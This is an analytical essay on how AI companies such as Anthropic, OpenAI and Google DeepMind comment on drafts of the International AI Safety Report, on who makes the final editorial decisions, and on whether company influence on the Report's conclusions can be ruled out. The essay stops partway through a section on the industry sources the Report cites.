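# AI companies as reviewers of the International AI Safety Report

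## How the Report is written and when companies comment

The International AI Safety Report (the Report) is a government-commissioned review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and how developers and governments can manage those risks. Its Chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. Companies have commented on drafts since the first full edition, in January 2025, and some of them, such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the systems the Report assesses. How much power this gives them depends on whether they can block or rewrite a finding or can only argue with the people who write it.

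The Report began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK Government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, sets out its terms. The countries present agreed to support an independent report on frontier AI, roughly the most capable models of the day. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio to lead a group of academics and promised them a Secretariat. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees would advise them. The group was to summarise existing research without adding new research or making policy or regulatory recommendations.

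An interim report followed in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The first full edition came out on 29 January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. Two shorter Key Updates came out in October and November 2025 because the field moves too quickly for a yearly publication (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *First Key Update*, 2025). The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026).

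Because the Report is barred from making recommendations, a company reviewing the draft has no proposed law to soften. It can still dispute the draft's descriptions, such as how strong the evidence for a risk is or how well a safeguard works. These judgements can influence policy because the Report is written for ministers and officials, but a change to one of them is much harder for an outsider to spot than a deleted recommendation would be.

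### From exclusion to invitation

Companies gave no input on the interim report. In a closing note to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) wrote that the team had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". Input came from the writers, the senior advisers and outside experts on particular sections, including a few civil society organisations. The report does cite company research. Its reference list marks with an asterisk each source published by an AI company and each preprint for which at least half the authors work at one.

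In the same note, Bengio reversed the policy for the next edition. He reasoned that companies had driven most of the recent advances in capability and were also doing research on assessing and reducing risk, which the interim report already cited. He therefore asked companies and civil society to email "submissions of evidence" to the Secretariat.

A company that submits evidence doesn't see what the writers make of it, whereas a reviewer sees the draft and can object to a particular sentence. By January 2025 companies were reviewing drafts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) thanks the industry and civil society organisations that reviewed the draft and credits their feedback with making it more comprehensive, so some comments did change the text, at least by adding to it. Neither edition explains how a call for evidence turned into a review of drafts, or what happened to the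 conflicts of interest that had kept companies out in May 2024.

The writing period for that edition ended on 5 December 2024, so the comments presumably arrived between the interim report and that date. The UK Government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official web page for the edition, adds only that the Secretariat organised the review and that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it "where needed". The same page states without qualification that industry had no influence over the content.

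### The steps of the 2026 review

The 2026 edition (Bengio, Clare et al.) gives the fullest account of the procedure, but only in a few lines. A team of more than 30 people writes the text under the Chair, two lead writers and the chapter leads. Outside experts on each subject read early drafts. The team then sends a consolidated draft to a wider set of readers: the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of Senior Advisers who are prominent researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, and representatives of industry and civil society organisations. Finally, the writers and the Chair consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate".

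Officially, companies first comment in the second round of review, when a full draft already exists. The edition gives no dates for the rounds, but two of Bengio's advisers served for a planning phase from February to July 2025, which suggests that the consolidated draft went out in the second half of that year. By then the team had probably made the large decisions.

One of those decisions narrowed the Report's scope. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaves out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. AI developers have an obvious commercial interest in several of these subjects. In his foreword, Bengio gives reasonable grounds for the change. He writes that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower Report complements the work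 of a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. He also mentions "extensive consultation" on the change but doesn't name anyone who took part. If companies were among those consulted, they had a say well before the consolidated draft, but nothing in the published account shows that they were.

The phrase "where appropriate" is also a loose rule, since it would fit a process in which the writers accepted nearly every company comment or one in which they rejected nearly all of them. The published procedure does not cover whether reviewers get a reply, whether companies read the whole draft or selected chapters, or whether they see the text again after revision. The edition does not include the reviewers' comments or any responses to them.

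The 2026 acknowledgements also list about 70 informal reviewers by name, without affiliations. They may well be the subject experts who read the early drafts, but the edition does not identify them as such. If they are, any who work for an AI developer commented at an earlier stage than the developer itself did.

There is even less evidence about the Key Updates, and it is unclear whether companies comment on them at all. The October 2025 update thanks five individuals for their comments and names no company. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025), published in November, describes the Panel's part as technical feedback only. The Australian Government's web page introducing the November update, *Second key update* (2025), lists a company, Harmony Intelligence, among the Australian contributors, along with three civil society groups. But the government revised that page in June 2026, and all four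 organisations are also on the reviewer lists of the full edition of February 2026, so the names may have been copied from that edition.

### Who has the last word

The UK Government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the principles and procedures for producing the Report. It dates from 1 February 2024, before any company had reviewed anything. Formally, the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the Report and makes the final decision on its scope, writers and content, including the wording of the final version. The Chair also appoints the senior advisers.

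Bengio used this authority at the end of work on the first full edition. After the writing period had closed, OpenAI shared early test results for a new model, o3, that were well above those of earlier systems. Bengio added a Chair's note to the front of the Report, written partly in the first person, in which he told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. Whether anyone outside the team reviewed the note is not public.

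The Secretariat, with staff from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, has an administrative role under these rules. It advises the Chair on choosing writers and on making the text suitable for a policy audience. It also collates the Panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. These duties do not include deciding what the Report concludes, although the staff who carry them out work closely with the text.

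The Panel's members meet at least twice while each report is being developed and give feedback on drafts. The Chair and Secretariat try to bring them to consensus, and if that fails, the Chair decides. The Panel then receives a near-final version, and any member who still disagrees can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix of the Report.

Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, used this right in the interim report. Its appendix, "Differing views", records Seoighe's concern that the tone was "excessively negative" and could leave policymakers thinking the outlook was bleak whatever they did. A second entry describes the lack of attention to human rights assessments as a significant omission and includes a request for more on AI's effects on education and democratic processes. The Chair did not have to rewrite anything in response.

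Companies have no equivalent standing. The principles and procedures don't mention company reviewers, so companies have no vote, no guaranteed sight of the near-final text and no right to a recorded dissent. (Strictly, the Panel has no vote either, since the Chair can overrule it.) If a developer objects that a draft overstates the danger of its models, the published Report will not show the objection, whether the writers reject it or tone the passage down. The lack of formal standing therefore limits what companies can force the writers to change, and it also hides any changes they obtain by persuasion.

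A company employee can get the Panel's stronger rights only as a government's nominee. The rules leave nominations to the countries and don't exclude people who work in industry. Japan's member, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice of July 2025, is Hiroaki Kitano, the chief technology officer of Sony Group. His membership doesn't amount to giving a leading developer a seat, since he was chosen by Japan rather than Sony, and Sony is not a frontier AI company.

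These rules may no longer have applied to the 2026 edition. The document includes a call for review and updating before any further reports, and its sections on organisation and procedure, which contain all the powers just described, cover only the two versions of the first report. The second version became the January 2025 edition, which the government says the team developed in line with the rules. No revised rules for 2026 appear to be public. The rules are hosted on the UK Government's page *International AI Safety Report* (2024), where the latest entry in the update log, from 4 July 2025, is only for a new list of Panel members. A revision could exist elsewhere, since the Report now has its own website.

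The main arrangement in the 2024 rules seems to have carried over. The 2026 edition assigns ultimate responsibility to the Chair in nearly the same words, and adds that the independent writing team "jointly had full discretion over its content". It is less clear whether the Panel's right of dissent also carried over. Neither full edition lists a "Differing views" appendix in its table of contents, which may mean only that nobody asked for one. Companies have now reviewed two full editions, but the only published rules date from before they became reviewers.

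### The invitation

The best public account of an invitation comes from AI Forum New Zealand, which the Report lists as a civil society reviewer. It announced that it was "one of only 80 organisations globally" invited to contribute to the 2025 edition. That edition names 33 reviewing organisations, 19 from civil society and 14 from industry.

The public record does not explain the gap of 47. Some organisations may have declined, never replied, or commented on condition of anonymity. The 80 may also include organisations that the Secretariat asked for evidence, under the call of May 2024, rather than for a review of the draft. The figure of 80 may be imprecise, since the same announcement dates the interim report to July 2024, two months after its actual publication. No breakdown of the 80 into companies and civil society has been published, so it is unknown how many invited companies are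 missing from the acknowledgements. No invitation figure seems to be available for the 2026 edition, which names 48 organisations.

It is also unclear how the organisers chose whom to invite. The 2025 list includes several organisations from Australia and Israel and others from New Zealand and Türkiye. All four countries have seats on the Panel, so Panel members or their governments may have suggested names, though this is a guess from the pattern.

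AI Forum New Zealand also cites the "confidential nature" of the exercise as its reason for forming a special sub-committee to write the response instead of consulting more widely. Most of the eight members it thanks came from businesses, including the telecoms company Spark and the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald. People employed in the private sector, though not by leading AI developers, therefore wrote much of a response that the Report counts as civil society's.

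Although the review was confidential, the association gave an outline of its comments. It broadly supported the Report, and asked for attention to the harm that biased algorithms and limited data do to Māori and other indigenous peoples. It also wanted more on data governance, including privacy and intellectual property, and on the convergence of AI with robotics and other technologies. The outline does not show which suggestions the writers adopted. Industry reviewers, from the large developers to small firms such as Advai and Harmony Intelligence, do not seem to have published any account of being invited or of what they told the writers. They may have worked under stricter terms than the New Zealand association did, or may have seen no reason to publicise comments on a draft. The confidentiality terms are not public.

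## Which companies each edition names

The Report identifies the companies that read its drafts only in its acknowledgements. Bengio's interim report of May 2024, written while companies were still excluded, thanks five UK-based organisations: the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, which also hosted the Secretariat. It also thanks three individuals, Dan Hendrycks, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Pamela Samuelson, but names no company. Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, was also an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, so the exclusion did not cover everyone with a link to a developer.

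The January 2025 edition lists 14 industry reviewers, and the February 2026 edition lists 18. Eleven companies appear in both. Neither edition gives a company's country or line of business, so the table below adds them, and some of the classifications are judgement calls.

| Type | Company | Country | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes |
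| Frontier developer | Google DeepMind | UK (US owner) | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier developer | Meta | US | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier developer | OpenAI | US | No | Yes |
| Other developer | Cohere | Canada | Yes | Yes |
| Other developer | Domyn | Italy | No | Yes |
| Other developer | G42 | United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes |
| Other developer | IBM | US | Yes | Yes |
| Other developer | Lelapa AI | South Africa | Yes | No |
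| Other developer | LG AI Research | South Korea | No | Yes |
| Other developer | Microsoft | US | Yes | Yes |
| Other developer | Naver | South Korea | No | Yes |
| Other developer | Zhipu.ai | China | Yes | No |
| Safety tester | Advai | UK | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tester | Harmony Intelligence | Australia | Yes | Yes |
| Consultancy | Deloitte | US and UK | Yes | Yes |
| Consultancy | Qhala | Kenya | No | Yes |
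| Other (language data) | Digital Umuganda | Rwanda | No | Yes |
| Other (model-sharing platform) | Hugging Face | US | Yes | Yes |
| Other (image library) | Shutterstock | US | Yes | No |
| Unclear | HumAIn | Unclear | No | Yes |

By this classification, frontier AI companies made up three of the 14 industry reviewers in 2025 and four of the 18 in 2026. Most of the others are smaller developers, and a few don't develop general-purpose models at all. Advai and Harmony Intelligence sell testing, so they may well gain if governments take AI risks more seriously. The industry reviewers therefore don't all share an interest in playing down the risks.

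Which companies count as "frontier" is debatable, and Microsoft could be classed either way. A looser test is whether a company has published a frontier safety framework, which is a plan for testing its most capable models and managing their risks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with such a plan. Six of them are on the 2025 list (Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft), and Naver and OpenAI bring the total to eight in 2026. These eight had a direct stake in the draft they read, because the 2026 edition covers frontier safety frameworks and notes that most of this risk management is still voluntary.

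HumAIn may be Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, but the edition gives no details to confirm this. It lists a separate HumAIne Foundation among the civil society reviewers.

### What changed between the editions

The number of companies rose, but their share of the named organisations fell from 42% to 38% because the civil society list grew faster, from 19 names to 30. Civil society reviewers were also more likely to return. All but one of the 19 from 2025 did, the exception being Australia's Temporary AI Expert Group, compared with 11 of the 14 companies.

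These shares depend on how the Secretariat sorted the organisations, and the sorting is loose. The 2026 civil society list includes NASSCOM, the trade association that represents India's technology companies. Some civil society reviewers also have a closer connection to the text than any industry reviewer. SaferAI, for example, employs one of the 2026 chapter leads, while no writer lists an affiliation with a company on the industry list.

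The newcomers made the industry list less American. Of the seven, only OpenAI is known to be a US company, and the others whose home country is clear come from Italy, Kenya, Rwanda and South Korea. All four countries have seats on the Expert Advisory Panel, which fits the guess that Panel members or their governments suggest reviewers. Lelapa AI, a South African company, fits that guess less well because South Africa had no Panel member when the company reviewed the 2025 draft.

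The United States had a Panel member in January 2025, but the 2026 edition does not list it among the countries that nominated one. Six US companies still reviewed the 2026 edition, not counting Google DeepMind and Deloitte.

### The missing companies

No reason for OpenAI's absence from the January 2025 reviewers seems to be public. The edition doesn't comment on the absence or say whether the Secretariat had invited the company. The Chair's note at the front of the edition is nevertheless mostly about OpenAI's o3 model.

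Zhipu.ai's absence from the 2026 list also has no public explanation. It was the only Chinese company among the 2025 reviewers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank that is also a civil society reviewer, Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign a set of safety commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024.

Two simple explanations can be ruled out: that Zhipu left the field, and that China withdrew from the Report. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that a model Zhipu released in June 2026, under its new name Z.ai, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. (Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model.) China still has a nominee on the 2026 Panel.

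Without Zhipu, the 2026 industry list has no Chinese developer. That absence matters most for the section on open-weight models, because Chinese companies are among the leaders in that field. Meta and Hugging Face could speak for open release in general, but neither could correct a mistake about how a Chinese developer tests its models. The writers could still have drawn on Chinese expertise from the Panel or from the two Senior Advisers at Tsinghua University.

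Several other large developers are missing from both editions, including Amazon, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI. Amazon and xAI have published frontier safety frameworks, as have Magic and NVIDIA, which are also missing, so publishing one doesn't guarantee a place on the list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to three companies, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, none of which has ever appeared as a reviewer.

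That overlap may exist because companies that put less work into safety have nobody to spare for reading a long draft, or because the Secretariat never asked them. Whatever the cause, the developers that comment are not a random sample, and any bias their comments introduce into the Report comes mainly from companies with relatively developed safety programmes. These companies may be more willing than their rivals to accept that the risks are serious, and they also have more reason to want their own safeguards described favourably.

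### The informal reviewers

The 2026 edition names 71 informal reviewers but not their employers. Many, such as the economist David Autor and Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, are academics or work at non-profits. At least three worked for AI companies. Allan Dafoe led work on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, James Manyika was a senior vice-president at Google, and Kush Varshney was a researcher at IBM.

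Google DeepMind and IBM are also on the industry list, so these three people don't add a new company to the review, but they do mean that the 18 industry entries understate how many company employees read some part of the draft. Comments from Google employees could have reached the writers through Google DeepMind's official review, through Dafoe and through Manyika. Dafoe may also have written part of the official review. Nothing in the edition shows whether any of the three was speaking for an employer.

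Other people on the list have weaker or past links to AI companies. Miles Brundage and Gretchen Krueger both left OpenAI in 2024, and Helen Toner sat on its board until 2023. Hendrycks, the xAI adviser from the interim report's acknowledgements, appears again, although xAI itself has never appeared. A former employee may be a company's sharpest critic, so these links are little guide to whether someone's comments favoured the company. A full count of company employees would require checking where all 71 people worked in the second half of 2025, which the edition does not list.

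The 2025 edition lists a smaller group of this kind under the heading "Special Thanks". The group is six individuals and Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. None of the seven is a developer, though one of the individuals, Rebecca Finlay, runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that several large technology companies founded.

Three of the informal reviewers, Ben Garfinkel, Theodora Skeadas and Tobin South, had been in the writing group for the 2025 edition. Eight of the 71 informal reviewers had also commented on one of the Key Updates, so the list may include people who helped at any point in the year, not only those who commented on the full edition.

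### The Key Updates

Neither Key Update names a company in its acknowledgements. Bengio's October 2025 update thanks Jean-Stanislas Denain, Marius Hobbhahn, José Hernández-Orallo, Vera Liao and Ray Perrault for their comments. Bengio's November 2025 update thanks Markus Anderljung, Tobin South and Leo Schwinn. Both updates list names without affiliations, as the full edition does. The November update would have particularly interested developers because it covers their safeguards and safety frameworks and includes a chart of how often attacks on their models succeed.

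The only sign of a company's involvement is the mention of Harmony Intelligence on the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page about the November update. The department's page on the October update and its page on the full edition, *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), also list the company, beside the same three civil society groups. The department revised all three pages on the same day, which makes it more likely that someone copied a single list across them. The page on the full edition also has a publication date a year too early, so these pages are weak evidence that Harmony Intelligence saw either update.

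The February 2026 edition seems to be the latest in the series, so its 18 names are the most recent list of industry reviewers.

### What a listing proves

An entry on the industry list is good evidence that someone at the company reviewed a draft, but it doesn't show how much they read or what they wrote. A company that sent one line of praise would have the same entry as one that disputed every chapter. The entry also doesn't show who reviewed the draft, and a safety researcher checking technical claims would probably send very different comments from a policy team protecting the company's reputation.

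The lists also can't show whether the writers accepted a particular company's comments. In the 2025 foreword, Bengio thanks the industry and civil society reviewers as a group, so the improvements he credits to them could have come mostly from either side. Comparing the two editions doesn't resolve this, because any gentler treatment of a subject in 2026 could have many causes besides OpenAI's arrival, including new research and a largely new writing team.

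Being listed as a reviewer does not mean that a company endorses the Report. According to its disclaimers, the Report does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, the writers, the advisers or the governments behind it. The disclaimers don't mention reviewers, presumably because nobody considered them responsible for the text. The 2025 edition describes itself as the work of 96 experts, which is the number of people it lists as Chair, Panel members, writers and Senior Advisers, not counting reviewers. A listed company could therefore reject the Report's findings without contradicting itself.

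## The case that companies were consulted but did not shape the conclusions

The people responsible for the Report say that companies advised on it but did not steer it. The UK Government's page for the January 2025 edition puts this most bluntly: "There was no industry or government influence over the content." The two full editions claim more narrowly that the independent experts who wrote the Report had full discretion over its content. On this view, company reviewers can supply information and point out mistakes, but they do not decide what the Report concludes.

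The organisers paid some attention to the distinction between advisers and companies. In the list of Senior Advisers for 2025, Bengio notes that Pascale Fung, an AI researcher, contributed before taking a role at Meta. He also writes in his foreword that it was important to him that the scientists had "complete independence", but he is describing an agreement with the UK Government and mentions no similar agreement with companies.

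None of these statements describes how the writers handled a particular company's comment. Neither the lead writers nor the Secretariat seems to have published an account of it.

### Why consult companies

Developers know things about their products that nobody else can find out. The 2026 edition gives three examples: the data used to train a model, safety problems that came up during development, and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also use internal systems that are more capable than anything they offer the public, so writers who rely only on published papers will tend to describe models that are already out of date. The 2025 edition had this problem with OpenAI's o3. Seeing the results early might have made the Chair's note unnecessary, though OpenAI might not have agreed to share them.

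The most developed version of this argument is in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), which followed a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School. It appeared in August 2024, between the interim report and the first full edition. The paper argues that scientific rigour favours peer-reviewed research, but peer review is slow and companies own much of the newest data. The interim report had no way to take in such data, which the paper lists as a limitation. The paper also acknowledges that conflicts of interest, legal concerns and competition could affect what companies choose to share.

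They propose keeping editorial control with independent academics, who would check company information against a high scientific standard before using it. They also propose trusted intermediaries to collect test results, figures on how people use the models, and evidence of harm, which the intermediaries could anonymise or aggregate before publication. They thought government AI safety institutes were well placed to do this. The UK's institute already helps run the Report's Secretariat.

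The authors have some ties to the report. Kwan Yee Ng was in the writing group for both full editions, and the 2025 Secretariat includes a Claire Dennis, presumably the paper's joint lead author. More importantly, they argue for getting data from companies, which supports Bengio's May 2024 call for evidence better than it supports showing companies a draft.

The main argument for showing companies a draft is that they can correct it. If the writers misstate the point at which a developer has promised to halt a release, the developer will notice immediately, whereas an academic reviewer may not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, similarly recommends giving companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in audits, while requiring auditors to prevent "undue influence on conclusions". But the proposal would also require auditors to disclose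 financial relationships and people to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. No published rules of this kind seem to cover the Report's company reviewers.

Corrections based on unpublished information are harder to handle. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so the writers could hardly cite a developer's private remark. They could ask the company to publish its evidence, ignore the remark, or qualify the sentence on trust. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the technology industry generates and controls the data that researchers need to study its products. That is the reason to consult companies, but it is also a reason to be careful with their answers, because the writers would often struggle to check them.

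### What "no influence" can mean

Read literally, the UK Government's sentence is wrong. The same page mentions "valuable input" from industry leaders. In his 2025 foreword, Bengio thanks industry and civil society reviewers for feedback that made the Report "more comprehensive than it otherwise would have been", and feedback can't do that without changing the content. The introduction to the 2026 edition says the Report incorporates feedback from industry, among others. In a foreword to the same edition, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, describes "industry partners" as working with governments and civil society to produce the analysis.

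According to the sentence, governments had no influence either, although their nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel comment on drafts. Whoever wrote it presumably meant only that nobody outside the writing team dictated the Report's conclusions.

A company's comment can have three effects on the text:

- It can correct a fact, such as what a safety policy requires.
- It can add material, such as a study that the writers had missed.
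- It can change a conclusion, such as how strong the evidence for a risk is.

In his foreword, Bengio comes close to acknowledging that reviewers' feedback led to additions, though he doesn't separate the companies' contribution from civil society's. Any competent review also leads to corrections. The official claim can therefore be true only of the report's conclusions.

Even when a company only adds evidence, the addition can change a conclusion. Suppose a draft describes the safeguards against misuse of AI in biology as weak, and a developer sends in three studies in which its safeguards worked. The writers add the studies, decide that "weak" is now too strong, and write "mixed" instead. If the studies are sound and representative, the review has worked as intended. But if the developer held back two other studies in which the safeguards failed, the Report has become less accurate, even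 though the writers had full discretion, because the quality of their decision also depended on what they had been told.

### The treatment of safety frameworks

The companies' frontier safety frameworks are a good place to look for influence, because most companies that have published one also reviewed the 2026 draft.

Bengio and colleagues describe companies' safety frameworks more critically than a company would describe its own. They call the frameworks' effectiveness "uncertain" and write that the frameworks may not ensure effective risk management on their own, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and don't fully align with international standards. They also note that there are no standardised external audits, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly.

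For comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Stelling, Murray and colleagues did the study for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted every best practice found among the twelve would have scored 51%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

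The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and the scoring involves judgement. The authors also accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Still, their criticisms are more pointed than the Report's. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

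The two assessments agree on a good deal, and the Report cites an earlier version of the SaferAI study for its point about quantitative thresholds. But the Report's discussion of the frameworks leaves out the scores. A long table lists each company's risk levels and safeguards but doesn't show which plans are better. The entry for Cohere, which came last in SaferAI's ranking, includes the statement that mitigations and controls "are in place for all systems and processes". This presumably summarizes Cohere's own document, but a reader could easily take it as a finding.

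Bengio and colleagues write that several developers updated their frameworks in 2025 and added sections on subjects such as harmful manipulation. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions also weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. A minister who read only the Report's account of the updates would think the frameworks were simply expanding.

The gentler treatment may have nothing to do with company comments. The writers call their discussion of risk management descriptive, and the Report isn't meant to grade companies. The SaferAI figures given here come from a version revised in March 2026, after the edition was out, and companies may have weakened some of their commitments just as recently. "Uncertain" is also a fair answer to whether the frameworks reduce risk in practice, which SaferAI didn't measure. Bengio was blunter in an interview about the 2026 edition,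 Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, where he said that efforts to reduce the risks were lagging.

SaferAI is also not a fully independent check on the Report. SaferAI's Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the scoring study, was a chapter lead on the Report, and his co-author Siméon Campos was an informal reviewer, so some agreement between the two documents is to be expected. But Murray's role also supports the official case, because a critic of the frameworks had a senior position on the writing team, while the companies that wrote the frameworks could only send comments.

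The 2026 edition has other findings that developers would dislike. It reports that companies' secrecy about training data can conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material, and that competition can penalise firms that invest heavily in reducing risk. Defenders of the process can reasonably cite such passages as evidence that companies had no veto, since a company with one would probably have used it to remove them.

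The passages are much weaker evidence that companies didn't soften anything. A reader who sees "uncertain" can't tell whether the draft used the same word or a harsher one, such as "poor". Comparing the published page with the draft that companies received would largely settle this, but no such draft is public. The interim report, written without companies, is the nearest substitute, but it helps little with the frameworks because most companies published theirs after it came out.

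### The narrower scope in 2026

Removing a whole subject would help a company more than softening a sentence about it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a blog post about the 2024 interim report, Bengio wrote that the report took "a broad view on AI safety", and listed bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright among the risks it covered. The January 2025 edition still had a section on each of these four subjects. The 2026 edition dropped all four sections, along with those on market concentration and the global divide in AI research. The footnote on the new scope doesn't name the last two.

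Besides the reasons in Bengio's foreword, the 2026 edition cites the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, to support its narrower scope. The declaration stressed safety risks at the frontier of AI but, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. It therefore allows the narrower scope but does not require it.

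The wish to complement the United Nations panel is a better reason, and later events partly support it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, released in July 2026, covers seven broad domains, including environmental implications and human rights. Bengio co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), so he is well placed to divide the work between the two reports. But none of the seven headings mentions bias, privacy or copyright, though bias and privacy could easily come under human rights. The UN report also came out five months after the 2026 edition, so the writers dropped these subjects before the panel had published anything on them.

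The idea of dividing the work is older than the companies' first known review. In August 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended a broad UN assessment alongside a separate yearly report on advanced AI. Companies are therefore less likely to have invented the division to escape scrutiny. However, the earlier recommendation doesn't explain the particular cuts, because Pouget and colleagues already considered the interim report narrow, and that report included all four subjects.

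Some companies did stand to gain. Developers face disputes over copyrighted training data, and the largest have little reason to want a government-backed chapter on market concentration. The remaining subjects also suit developers better in one respect, because they can point to plans they already have. Most frontier safety frameworks deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI.

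But the new scope isn't especially comfortable for frontier AI companies, since it focuses more on their most capable models. The 2026 edition still covers job losses, and a new section on human autonomy discusses loneliness among some users of AI companions. If companies had chosen the subjects, they would probably have left these out too.

No public evidence shows that any company asked for the change. The 2025 edition, which companies also reviewed, kept all four subjects, so any request to drop them at that stage failed. AI Forum New Zealand, the only reviewer known to have outlined its comments, wanted more coverage of three of them. Developers could still have been among the unnamed people consulted about the 2026 scope.

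## The case that company influence cannot be ruled out

Nobody has shown that a company changed one of the Report's conclusions, and no critic seems to have published a detailed argument that one did. But outsiders can't see what changes the companies asked for, companies wrote a good part of the evidence, and some contributors have worked for or founded AI companies. Influence by any of these routes might not be visible in the text.

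### Undisclosed interests and comments

The UK Government's principles and procedures require reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". They also call for an open and publicly known process, with an exception for government confidentiality and security classification but not for company confidentiality. The sections on organisation and procedure cover only the first two versions of the report, but these principles have no such limit, so they may still apply.

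Neither full edition lists declarations of interest, reviewers' comments or writers' responses in its table of contents, and none of these seems to be public elsewhere. Both editions give employers for the writers and Senior Advisers. A company reviewer's name is nearly enough to show its interest, since anyone who sees Anthropic on the list can find out that it sells AI models. An individual's affiliation shows much less, because that person may also have shares, consulting fees or a research grant.

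The organisers could argue that the principle doesn't extend to reviewers, because the rules use "contributors" to mean the writers and senior advisers. Even on that reading, the writers' and advisers' interests should be public.

The government assessed conflicts of interest when it hired Mila to recruit and pay the people needed to produce the 2026 edition. The procurement notice for the £720,000 contract, *International Resource* (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, 2025), confirms that the assessment exists but doesn't describe it. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that a minister was asked in the House of Lords whether the government would publish the assessment or a summary, and replied that the law requires only confirmation that it exists. Kahl points out that keeping the assessment confidential doesn't mean it wasn't done. But it concerned a contract with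 Mila, so it probably didn't cover the companies that would later comment on the draft.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, discloses far more about its reviews. Its procedures require it to publish the review drafts, the comments on them and the authors' responses once a report is final. A reader who suspects that an oil company softened a sentence can look up the comments on it and the authors' replies.

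The IPCC is less open about its authors' interests. According to *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), IPCC contributors disclose their interests confidentially to a standing committee, whereas the European Medicines Agency puts individual members' forms in a searchable database. The paper also notes that governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers line by line, a power no government has over the Report. The IPCC is therefore a good model for publishing comments, but not for independence in general.

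The Report also differs from the IPCC in who makes the rules. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a plenary of all member states decides the IPCC's procedures, including its conflict-of-interest policy. The Report has no such assembly, so no outside body can require its organisers to publish declarations of interest.

There are good reasons to keep a review confidential. A developer might tell the writers about an unfixed weakness in a safeguard, but would leave this out if its comment were going online. Some comments on biological weapons could be dangerous to publish. Answering every comment in public would also take time, and the Report comes out roughly once a year, whereas the IPCC spends several years on an assessment.

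These reasons justify secrecy during the review better than afterwards. The IPCC also keeps its drafts confidential until the report is final. The Secretariat could do the same and then publish the comments with sensitive passages removed, or at least list the changes each company asked for and say whether the writers made them. With 48 organisations reviewing the 2026 edition, this would be a much smaller job than the IPCC's, whose latest report on the physical science of climate change drew more than 78,000 comments.

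Declarations of interest would take even less work. Tucker and colleagues end their article with one. In it, Dignum discloses having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel they criticise.

### Evidence that companies produce

A company can affect the Report without reading a draft if the writers rely on its published tests. The 2026 edition's section on biological and chemical risks is a useful example because it is short and much of it covers how models perform in tests before release.

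The section's text, boxes and figures cite 81 different sources. As in the interim report, an asterisk marks industry sources, which Bengio and colleagues define as those published by a for-profit AI company or written mostly by its staff. By that definition, 18 of the 81 (22%) are industry sources.

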